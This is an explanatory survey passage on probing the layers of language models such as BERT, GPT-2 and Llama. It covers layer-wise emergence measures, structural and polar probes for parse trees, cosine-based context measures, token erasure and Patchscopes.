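A small example with invented scores and mixing weights shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose a model has layers 0 to 3, and a probe scores 60, 80, 88 and 90 on them. For simplicity, suppose also that giving the probe the earlier layers as well doesn't change its scores.

| Layer | Score | Gain | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | 0.1 |
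| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 90 | 2 | 0.4 |

The peak is at layer 3. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0. The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 30 = 1.4.

The peak is the right layer to use for a classifier, but it is a poor guide to where the model computes something, because a layer that mostly passes on earlier results can still have the highest score. It is also unstable. If the last score were 87 instead of 90, the peak would move to layer 2, even though the curve would barely change.

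The centre of gravity describes which layers one trained probe relies on. *A Matter of Framing* (2020), a study of how the choice of linguistic formalism affects probing results, treats the mixing weights as a probability distribution over layers. The centre is the average of that distribution, and very different distributions can have the same average. For example, a probe that puts all its weight on layer 12 has the same centre as one that divides it equally between layers 0 and 24. A layer with larger activations also contributes more to the mix at the same weight.

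The expected layer is closest to the everyday meaning of "emerges", but it depends heavily on the starting score. If layer 0 scored 79 instead of 60 and the scores at layers 1 to 3 stayed the same, the gains would be 1, 8 and 2, and the expected layer would rise from 1.4 to 2.1. A dataset with more words that are easy to label without context can therefore make a property appear to emerge later.

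### Does BERT really follow a pipeline?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the order statistically instead of judging it from a chart, by calculating how closely each measure correlated with the positions of the eight tasks in the traditional pipeline. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the centre of gravity it was 0.319, which with eight tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

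They also argued that the strong result has another explanation. Tasks late in the pipeline have the most evenly spread gains across the layers, which automatically gives them a high expected layer. If each of 24 layers added the same amount, the expected layer would be 12.5, although no layer would matter more than any other. A task whose gains come mainly in the first few layers gets a much lower number. The correlation between pipeline position and how uneven the gains were was −0.869, almost as strong as the correlation between pipeline position and expected layer. In six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came at layer 1. Niu and colleagues therefore considered the expected layer "uninterpretable" as a location. They thought the data fitted equally well with surface, grammatical and semantic information being present together in all the layers.

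This is a good objection to treating the expected layer as a location, but the weak correlation for the centre of gravity is a weaker one. That correlation includes relations and proto-roles, which Tenney and colleagues had already described as having no clear location. Nearly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre close to 12 whatever the task, which probably lowered the correlation. The narrower claim about the order of the other tasks could still be true.

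Niu and colleagues also re-analysed a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, who had trained a separate probe at each layer of the 12-layer BERT. The study's often-quoted conclusion was that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Sentence length and word content did peak early, at layers 3 and 4. But the three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, and so did four of the five semantic ones. Some peaks were also too small to mean much, as on verb tense, where scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points across layers 6 to 11. The rank correlation between the tasks' peak layers and the supposed order was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks.

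They then built a probe that learns separate layer weights for each sentence, and these weights varied a good deal. When the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the standard deviation of the top-weighted layer across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another that differed only in its random seed. A chart of average weights doesn't show this variation.

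A method that doesn't train a classifier on linguistic labels also provides evidence for a rough order. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a normal distribution to the activations of ordinary sentences at each layer, then measured how improbable the activations of odd sentences were. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors generally began to stand out at earlier layers than violations of meaning, while violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. This supports a broad tendency for grammar to come before meaning, but not a detailed pipeline of stages.

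### Counting what each layer adds

If the question is where a property emerges, the improvement from one layer to the next matters more than the total score. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, based a set of measures on this idea. The simplest is the difference in accuracy between neighbouring layers. But a layer may add something new while losing something old, and the two changes can cancel out. Their preferred measure therefore gives the probe both layers at once:

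gain(ℓ) = accuracy(layers ℓ and ℓ−1 together) − accuracy(layer ℓ−1)

Each layer's share is its positive gain divided by the sum of all positive gains. With the simple differences from the worked example, layer 1's share is two thirds, layer 2's is just over a quarter and layer 3's is one fifteenth. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these shares. Reporting all the shares avoids reducing the curve to one number.

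Kunz and Kuhlmann compared two pairs of tasks in 12-layer BERT models for seven languages. In the first pair, the probe tags the part of speech of words that have their most frequent one and of words that don't, such as "love" used as a verb if it is usually a noun. In the second, it finds the word that a given word depends on grammatically (the parent) or the word that the parent depends on (the grandparent). They expected unusual tags and grandparents to appear at later layers, because both seem to need more context. The table gives the average layer at which each measure was highest.

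| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy with layer 0 added | Gain over previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy followed the expected order within each pair, but the gains didn't. Unusual tags had their largest gain earlier than frequent ones, because the starting vectors helped the probe little with unusual tags and the first layer to add context helped a lot. On average, the first three layers contributed about 76% of the total gain for both kinds of tag. The middle layers had the highest accuracy mainly because they preserved and slightly improved what the first layers had added.

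The results also differed between models. Accuracy on the most frequent tags peaked at layer 2 in the Turkish model and layer 6 in the German one. The first layer contributed 44% of the gain for these tags in the Finnish model and none of it in the German and Turkish ones. Because different groups trained the models on different text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from that of the model. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that the patterns were not robust and that this raised doubts about probing in general.

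The argument for counting gains is convincing if the aim is to test for a pipeline, because that test depends on when a result first appears, not on how long later layers keep it. But a large gain at layer 1 may reflect only the neighbouring words. For example, "to" before "love" strongly suggests that "love" is a verb, and a probe can use this hint without any fuller analysis of the sentence.

### The middle layers, and which middle

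*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence, a systematic review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of the probing studies, 56 reported where syntactic information was easiest to read, most often in the middle layers. These studies generally described the middle layers as better than the others, not as the only place where syntax could be found. The review also found the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers somewhat subjective.

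Graichen and colleagues classified the results of 147 probing studies. Probes recovered the syntactic information being tested for in 85% of them, and the rest had mixed or negative results. The success rate hardly varied between kinds of syntax, even though the models' performance did. Models handle agreement, for example, better than phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. A successful probe is therefore a poor indicator of how well a model can use the information the probe detects.

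The agreement on the middle layers is weaker than 56 studies would suggest, because many of them studied the same few models. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58%. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compared 12-layer relatives of BERT and found that the location varies even within this family.

A more basic difference between BERT and current chatbots is that BERT is an encoder, which reads the text on both sides of each word, while chatbots are decoders, which use only the preceding text. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) compared 31 models of both types without using any labels. They reduced the activations at each layer to their main directions and measured where these changed course most sharply from layer to layer. On average, the sharpest turn came at 56% of the depth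 in 13 encoders trained to produce text embeddings (vectors for searching and comparing texts), 89% in 12 embedding models built on decoders, and 78% in six ordinary decoders. These results don't show where models represent grammar, but they are a reason not to assume that the middle of BERT corresponds to the middle of a newer model.

Some properties of a word can be read from the first layer, so asking where they emerge is not useful. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probed 25 models, from BERT to recent decoders with about 8 billion parameters, for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes read inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy barely changed with depth, probably because endings such as "-ed" already reveal much of the answer at the start. Accuracy on the dictionary form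 began at 80% to 100% and declined with depth. In Turkish, where a word can have many forms, it dropped from 95% to 25%.

The two curves are not fully comparable, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, and rare words caused many of the errors. Selectivity, which corrects for memorisation by subtracting the probe's accuracy on a control task, was close to zero for the dictionary form. The paper attributed this to the probes relying on surface correlations, but the control task also requires the probe to identify the word, so the two accuracies would be similar even if the activations identified words perfectly.

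Meaning can be harder to read at the end of a model than in the middle. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that intermediate layers are often more informative than the last one for practical tasks. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) examined 58 properties of words in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. The properties came mostly from human experiments and surveys, and included how concrete a word is, how pleasant it is, and how early people learn it. A linear probe predicted each property's value from the word's activation. Each probe's score was its R², the share of the variation between words that it accounts for, minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled values. By this score, the last layer was not the best for any property in any model.

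The finding that late layers do worse is secure for decoders but less so for encoders. In decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the model in less than 1% of cases, with or without subtracting the shuffled probe's score. In encoders, it was there in 7% of cases with the subtraction and 30% without it. The shuffled probes had negative R² values, down to −0.58, which means they did worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so the subtraction favors layers where the shuffled probe did especially badly.

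Tikhomirova and Wulff also calculated a centre of mass, which weights each layer's depth by how far its score exceeds that of the worst layer. For the scores 60, 80, 88 and 90, this gives 0.71 of the depth, or layer 2.1, which is a fourth answer for the same curve. On this measure, word frequency came early, while concreteness and pleasantness came later. With activations averaged over 50 sentences per word, the order of the properties was similar across models. The correlations were always above 0.30 and reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. The absolute positions were less stable. When the model received the word alone, the peaks came later. The choice of input changed the curves about as much as the choice of model.

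A smooth layer curve can also track the wrong property. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations from Llama 3 models reveal rhetorical parallels in Latin sermons. The probe had to rank passages by how closely they paralleled a given one. In a model with 16 layers, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.73 in the first layers to 0.93 or 0.94 around layers 8 and 9. But parallel passages are usually close together in the text, and a baseline using only the distance between passages scored 0.98. Adding the activations to this baseline made almost no difference. The curve may show only where information about position becomes easy to read, rather than a literary ability emerging halfway through the model.

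### Why a late fall need not mean loss

Many layer curves fall towards the end, but a lower score at a later layer doesn't prove that the model has discarded information, because a probe can do worse even when it is given more information. Tenney and colleagues found this with cumulative probes, each of which receives all the layers that the previous one had, plus one more. The scores sometimes dropped when one of the last layers was added. They attributed the drops to the probe overfitting to distracting features in the new layer.

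In a second example, ResNet-50, the probes' error rose slightly at block 8, then fell again at block 9. Since block 9 gets all its input from block 8, block 8 must still have contained the information, but in a form that the probe could not use as well. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single token position in a language model, because attention can bring information back from other positions.

A fall in a probe's accuracy may also reflect a change in a different property from the one on the chart. To predict a word's most frequent tag, a probe mainly needs to identify the word. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's models, accuracy on these tags peaked at layer 3.6 on average, but when the probe also received the word's starting vector, the peak moved to layer 7.3. In the English model, it moved from layer 4 to layer 10. Part of the fall after the early layers therefore occurred because the word became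 harder to identify, even though later layers still added information about its grammatical role. This change is expected in a decoder, because the last layers have to predict the next word, and the current word no longer needs to be as easy to identify.

A probe's accuracy can also fall across layers because the method limits what the probe receives. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish idioms such as "bite the bullet" from plain sentences in two models with a billion parameters each. In Llama 3.2, accuracy climbed to 97.5% from layer 12 onwards. In Gemma 3, it started at 85% and fell almost to chance by the last layer, even though the distance between the average idiom and the average plain sentence grew until layer 25. They suggested that the information was still there but no longer linearly readable. However, their linear probe received only 15 of the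 1,152 entries in each Gemma activation, chosen at each layer for their large variation and not for their relation to idioms. A linear probe on the whole activation might still have succeeded. The growing distance is also weak evidence that the information remained, since distance can increase simply because the activations get larger. The study used only 40 sentences, so the opposite trends in the two models may not appear in a larger set.

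## Parse trees measured as distances

A part-of-speech probe reads one activation and outputs one label. A sentence's grammatical structure consists of links among all its words, so it doesn't fit this format. An edge probe classifies the relation between two spans, but someone has to pick the related spans first. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the whole parse tree can be read from the distances between the words' activations.

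### A tree as a table of distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The chef burned the soup", "chef" and "soup" both depend on "burned", and each "the" depends on the noun after it. "Burned" depends on nothing, so it is the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

| | The | chef | burned | the | soup |
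|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **chef** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **burned** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **soup** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs at distance 1 are the links, so the table contains the whole tree except for the direction of each link. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) showed that the ranking of the distances alone is enough to recover the tree.

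Tree distance can be very different from distance in the text. Hewitt's example in a companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, is "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree. Five words separate "chef" from "was", yet they are only one link apart because the chef is the one out of food.

Ordinary distance between points can't reproduce even a small tree, such as a head with three dependents. Each dependent should be at distance 1 from the head and 2 from the other dependents. Two dependents can be 2 apart only if they are on exactly opposite sides of the head, and three points can't all be opposite one another.

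Squared distance solves the problem. Put the head at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from the head to each dependent is 1, and between any two dependents it is 1² + 1² = 2. The same construction works for any tree if each link gets its own direction, at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than unsquared ones but did not settle why. This property is probably part of the reason.

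### The structural probe, step by step

Activations contain a great deal besides grammar, so their raw distances are unlikely to match the tree. The structural probe therefore looks for a part of the activation space where they do. Its only parameters are the entries of a matrix B with k rows, which turns each activation h into a list of k numbers. The predicted distance between words i and j is

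d(i, j) = |B(h_i − h_j)|²

Training adjusts B by gradient descent to minimise the average error over all pairs of words in a sentence, summed over all sentences:

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) · Σ over i, j of | tree distance(i, j) − |B(h_i − h_j)|² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence, which has n² pairs if each order counts separately. The same B has to work for every sentence. Multiplying by B is linear, but squaring is not, so the probe is not linear in the strict sense of a weighted sum.

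For a new sentence, the probe predicts the distance between every pair of words. An algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can do this by linking pairs in order from closest to farthest, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. If the predictions are 1.2 for "chef" and "burned", 1.4 for "burned" and "soup", and 1.9 for "chef" and "soup", it links the first two pairs and skips the third.

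A second probe, with its own matrix, predicts a word's depth in the tree, the number of links between the word and the root, as |Bh|². In the example, the depth is 0 for "burned", 1 for "chef" and "soup", and 2 for each "the". These depths give the missing directions, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### What the probe found in ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. The table gives the share of links in the correct tree that the distance probe recovered (the unlabelled undirected attachment score, or UUAS), the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe found the root.

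| Input to the probe | Links recovered | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors (layer 0) | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Untrained recurrent network on the same vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
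| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Nearly half of all links connect neighbouring words, so a score of 49% requires no knowledge of grammar. The untrained network is the most informative baseline. On part-of-speech tags, a linear probe on such a network came within one percentage point of ELMo's first layer. On trees, the gap was 17 points. Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained network's trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. The structural probe therefore gives much clearer evidence than the part-of-speech probe that training mattered.

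The matrix can also be small. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 entries, but increasing the number of rows in B beyond 64 or 128 did not improve the trees. The limit was about the same for all three models, and Hewitt and Manning could not explain why. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this design, training one matrix with 64 rows at each layer.

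### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe could link "chef" to "burned" without using grammar, because the two words often occur together. To test this, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in test sentences with invented words. "The chef burned the soup" might become "The prouse glinched the snoob". The grammatical endings, small words and correct tree stay the same, so a probe that used only grammar should do equally well on both versions.

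They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The perceptron probe uses the same formula as the structural probe but is trained to get the tree right rather than match every distance. The perceptron probe's UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. For BERT, its UUAS was still 20.4 points higher than that of the same probe on context-free word vectors with word positions added.

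The structural probe's results need careful interpretation. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared them with a baseline that ignores the words and, for each sentence length, links the positions that are most often linked in the training data. When the words were changed, BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. The baseline's score doesn't depend on the words, so the models' correlations themselves fell by only 0.041 and 0.057. The leads were small to begin with because sentences of the same length tend to have similar trees. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

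The experiment shows that both probes use clues from particular words, so their usual scores overstate how much grammar they detect. It doesn't show that the models lack grammar, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not claim this. The probes were not trained on activations from invented words. A fairer test would include such words in training, but there were too few of them.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also objected that trees without directions or labels are a very simplified version of grammar. Five words can form only 125 such trees. With directions and 36 types of relation, the number is just over a billion, so a correct guess is much less likely.

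### Adding the type and direction of a link

The distance probe assigns the same tree to "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that distance shows whether two words are linked, while the direction from one to the other shows how. Their polar probe also has a single matrix B, but its training has a second goal. For two linked pairs of words, it compares the vectors B(h_i − h_j) by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The error to minimise is

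(cosine − 1)² if the two links have the same type, and (cosine)² if they don't

The probe labels a new link by comparing the link's vector with the combined vector for each type of link in the training data, such as subject or object. The closest match gives the type, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

The two goals can conflict. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", the link from "believes" to "expects" has the same type as the link from "expects" to "moves". If both are steps of length 1 in the same direction, "believes" and "moves" are 2 apart, so their squared distance is 4, but their tree distance is 2. No matrix can satisfy both goals exactly on such a sentence. In practice, the polar probe still recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

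Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how reliably links of the same type had more similar directions than links of different types, where 50% is chance. The polar probe scored 95%, the raw activations 80% and the structural probe 74%. The structural probe's matrix therefore loses some of the information about type that the raw activations contain. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%.

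On the strictest measure, which counts a link only if its direction and type are also correct, layer 16 was the best layer in all three models, scoring 70.2% in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 7B and 60.6% in Mistral 7B. The matching layer number is a coincidence, since layer 16 is two thirds of the way through BERT-large but halfway through the other two. BERT's higher score doesn't mean that it encodes more grammar, because the other two models are decoders, so their activation at "chef" can't contain anything about a verb that comes later.

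### Which parts of the tree come first

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the same method to parts of a tree. It compared the links within phrases, such as those in "a major stir", with the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, such as "caused" and "stir" in "The concert caused a major stir". Like Tenney and colleagues, the study gave each probe a mix of one layer and all earlier ones, but used structural probes. It then calculated an expected layer for each group of links. The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser.

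In BERT-base and BERT-large, phrases became readable at earlier layers than links to the main verb for all four sentence patterns. In two sizes of GPT-2, the expected layers were close together, which suggests that both kinds of link form in parallel. The order in BERT may partly reflect how far apart the words are, because links between neighbouring words may become readable earlier. Phrases consist mostly of neighbouring words, while "caused" and "stir" have two words between them. The study also did not control for word meaning, a limitation noted in the paper.

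A second experiment related this order to the models' mistakes. Each model had to prefer sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to versions with the wrong verb form ("avoids"). The links to the main verb tended to form earlier when BERT-base failed than when it succeeded, but later when BERT-large failed. *Derivational Probing* concluded that there is an optimal time for assembling the sentence. This is weak evidence, because BERT-base got only 16 of 1,000 pairs wrong and BERT-large 17, and the two models deviated in opposite directions. The experiment also didn't change the timing to test whether it affected the errors.

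### When the geometry doesn't fit

A structural probe tests a precise hypothesis about how a model represents grammar. The hypothesis is that one matrix, the same for all sentences, can transform the model's word vectors so that the squared distance between any two words in a sentence matches their distance in the parse tree. A high score on new sentences, well above the baselines, supports this hypothesis. A low score counts against this particular geometry, but the model could still represent the tree in another way.

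The probes can fail even on simple sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the structural and polar probes on 80,000 constructed sentences. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", which made the tree wrong. It did so more often when both nouns could agree with the verb. Adverbs between subject and verb also caused errors, and a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The predictability of the words made little difference. This is compatible with the nonsense-sentence result, because unexpected words still have the familiar meanings that invented words lack.

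These errors could have several causes. Most links in the training sentences connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour them. The model may represent trees on a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or it may have parsed the sentence wrongly. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they have tried other forms of probe, including distances in curved spaces and the nonlinear mapping in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021). The same caution applies to structures other than trees, such as the days of the week, which form a circle.

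A probe's score depends on its training goal as well as its formula. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that had equally few parameters. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 percentage points more in English. BERT-large's 82.5% is therefore not the most that its activations can reveal about the tree, and Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to score higher. They chose a more restrictive probe because we can learn something specific from its success about how the model arranges the words.

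## How the vector at one token changes with depth

A structural probe compares the vectors of different words at one layer. Researchers can also follow the vector at one token position through all the layers. For example, the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" might consist of five tokens: "Diana", a comma, "Princess", "of" and "Wales". Before the first layer, the vector at the last position is the one for "Wales", and in most current models it is the same whatever the surrounding text. Six layers later, one model can describe Diana when it receives the vector at that position and no other information about her.

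### Three simple measurements

The simplest measurement compares the activation at a given layer with the vector that the token started from. The usual tool is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

As with the polar probe, 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, whatever the vectors' lengths.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the cosine between a token's starting vector and its later activation can fall even if no layer changes the original information. Suppose the starting vector for "Wales" is (1, 0) and the layers add (0, 3). The sum is (1, 3), and its cosine with the starting vector is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The first entry is still 1, so a linear probe could read it easily. A low cosine means that the starting vector is now a small part of the activation, but the information may still be there.

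Another measurement, self-similarity, compares a word's vectors in different sentences. It is the average cosine between the vectors at a given layer, taken over all pairs of the word's occurrences. If "Wales" occurs in three sentences and the three cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its self-similarity is 0.8. Self-similarity is 1 at a layer where context has no effect.

The most direct test is a probe that predicts the token at the current or previous position. The probe can detect the token's identity even when that identity is a small part of the activation, but it needs a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 entries, that is about 131 million weights.

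### Why raw cosines need a baseline

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured self-similarity in ELMo, BERT-base and the 12-layer GPT-2. It first measured the average cosine between unrelated words, which would be 0 if activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the activations lie in a narrow cone, and the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

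One large entry that all activations share is enough to produce such a cone. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, but without the first entry they would be at right angles. Some models have entries so large that one can determine the cosine almost alone. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama 3 8B stayed around 30 to 40.

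Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline, the average cosine of randomly chosen words at the same layer. If random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that two occurrences of "Wales" are less alike than two unrelated words. After the subtraction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the least self-similar, although they don't have many different meanings. The variety of a word's contexts seems to affect its self-similarity more than its ambiguity does.

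Subtracting the baseline can mislead when the baseline is close to 1. If it is 0.99, the corrected value can't be higher than 0.01, so GPT-2's last layer would seem almost entirely context-specific whatever its activations were like. A fall between layers 2 and 8, where the baseline hardly changes, is safer evidence that the vectors are becoming more context-specific. An alternative is to subtract the average activation from every vector before calculating cosines, which removes the part the vectors share.

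Context also doesn't always make the vectors for words in the same sentence more alike. In ELMo, they became more alike with depth. In BERT, they became less alike, though they stayed more similar than vectors for random words. In most layers of GPT-2, they were about as similar as vectors for random words.

### The training objective affects what fades

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) asked why some networks keep a token's identity and others lose it. They trained networks with the same six-layer design on the same text for three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words as BERT does, and translating.

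To measure identity, they chose 100 words and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. They then added 9,000 occurrences of ten easily confused words, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". At each layer, they found the activations closest to each occurrence of the chosen word and counted how many belonged to the same word.

| Training task | Identity of the current token |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Fades with depth |
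| Fill in masked words | Fades, then returns in the top layers |
| Translate | Mostly stays |

The differences follow from what each network has to produce. A next-word predictor needs little information about the current word once it has taken that word into account. In this network, information about the previous token also decreased, while information about the next one increased. A masked-word network has to output the word at the current position, and a translation network has to pass on every word of the source sentence. The pattern was the same for two language pairs, different random starting weights, and training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs.

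Voita and colleagues concluded that the masked-word network loses part of the token's identity and then recovers it from the surrounding words. The loss is less certain than the recovery. Nearest neighbours depend mainly on the entries that contribute most to the distance between activations, so the token's identity could remain in a few entries that contribute little. A second method, which grouped the activations into 10,000 clusters, has the same limitation.

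Chatbots are first trained to predict the next word, and the dictionary form of a word becomes harder for probes to read in their deeper layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found a similar decline during training in OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, where probe accuracy for the dictionary form was highest at early checkpoints and tended to fall afterwards. This fits the idea that next-word training makes the dictionary form harder to read.

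### The last token of a name

The change is much sharper at the end of names than averages over all tokens suggest. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Separate probes predicted the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text and tested them on factual prompts, such as "Mount Passel is in", that the model completed correctly. There were 5,063 such prompts for Llama 2.

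At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. So a probe on the activation at "Wales" would soon fail to recover either "Wales" or "of". The drop was much milder at the first and middle tokens of the same subjects, and it did not appear at other words in the prompts. It did appear at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words. Feucht and colleagues called this effect token erasure, and it happens without any intervention on the model.

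A shortage of names in the probes' training data probably doesn't explain the failure, because the probes should then also have failed on the first and middle tokens of names. The test sequences were also about equally rare in the training text whether or not they were names.

The pattern is clear on average but unreliable for individual words. Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score based on how far the probes' confidence fell between layers 1 and 9, and used the score to find token sequences that the model treats as units. In Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama 3. In both models, the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. Some of the other sequences may also be units, but we have no list of a model's true units to check them against.

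### Copying the vector into a second prompt

A token probe can only identify tokens, so it can't show what information has replaced them. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used the language model itself to find out. They ran the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the activation at "Wales" from one layer. Then they ran it on a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ended in a placeholder, "x". At the same layer, they replaced the placeholder's activation with the saved one, the only information carried over from the first prompt, and let the model continue the text. Following the pattern in the list, the model wrote a description of whatever the activation represented.

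The model was Vicuna 13B, a chatbot built on Llama. The descriptions are shortened here.

| Layer | Description | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort | A royal title |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles | Diana |

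Nearer words seem to take effect before more distant ones. The interpretation of "Alexander the Great" changed in a similar way, from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. But the result at layer 6 doesn't prove that information from the word "Diana" had reached the last position, because the model could have guessed the most famous Princess of Wales from the title alone. Running the same test on "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would distinguish between the two explanations.

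For a broader test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from a question-answering dataset and compared the model's descriptions with Wikipedia's. The overlap in wording grew over the first five layers and then slowly shrank, and it was much lower for the rare entities. The later decline may come from the method, because the original "x" is still present in the layers below the replacement, where the tokens the model writes next can attend to it.

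The layer at which a name becomes recognisable also depends on the set-up. In a companion article, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) inserted the saved activation at the first layer of the second prompt instead of the matching layer. They used another language model to score the descriptions and found that names typically became recognisable within the first 20 of 40 layers.

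The method shows that the model can extract the information from the activation with help from all the layers that follow. This is a weaker claim than linear readability because the later layers can add facts, which also makes the method hard to compare with probes. On 12 tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, copying the activation was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six and significantly less accurate on one. For naming a company's chief executive, copying scored 48% and the probe scored 5%. But a probe can only output answers from its training data, and few companies share a chief executive, so it would usually lack the right name for a new company. Copying also got one attempt at each of GPT-J's 28 layers and was scored as correct if any attempt succeeded.

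### How the pieces become a word

Some words are split into several tokens, which the model has to identify as one word. "Unhappiness", for example, might become "un", "h" and "appiness". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes such words from nonsense. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. Their classifier labelled each activation by its four nearest neighbours in the training set.

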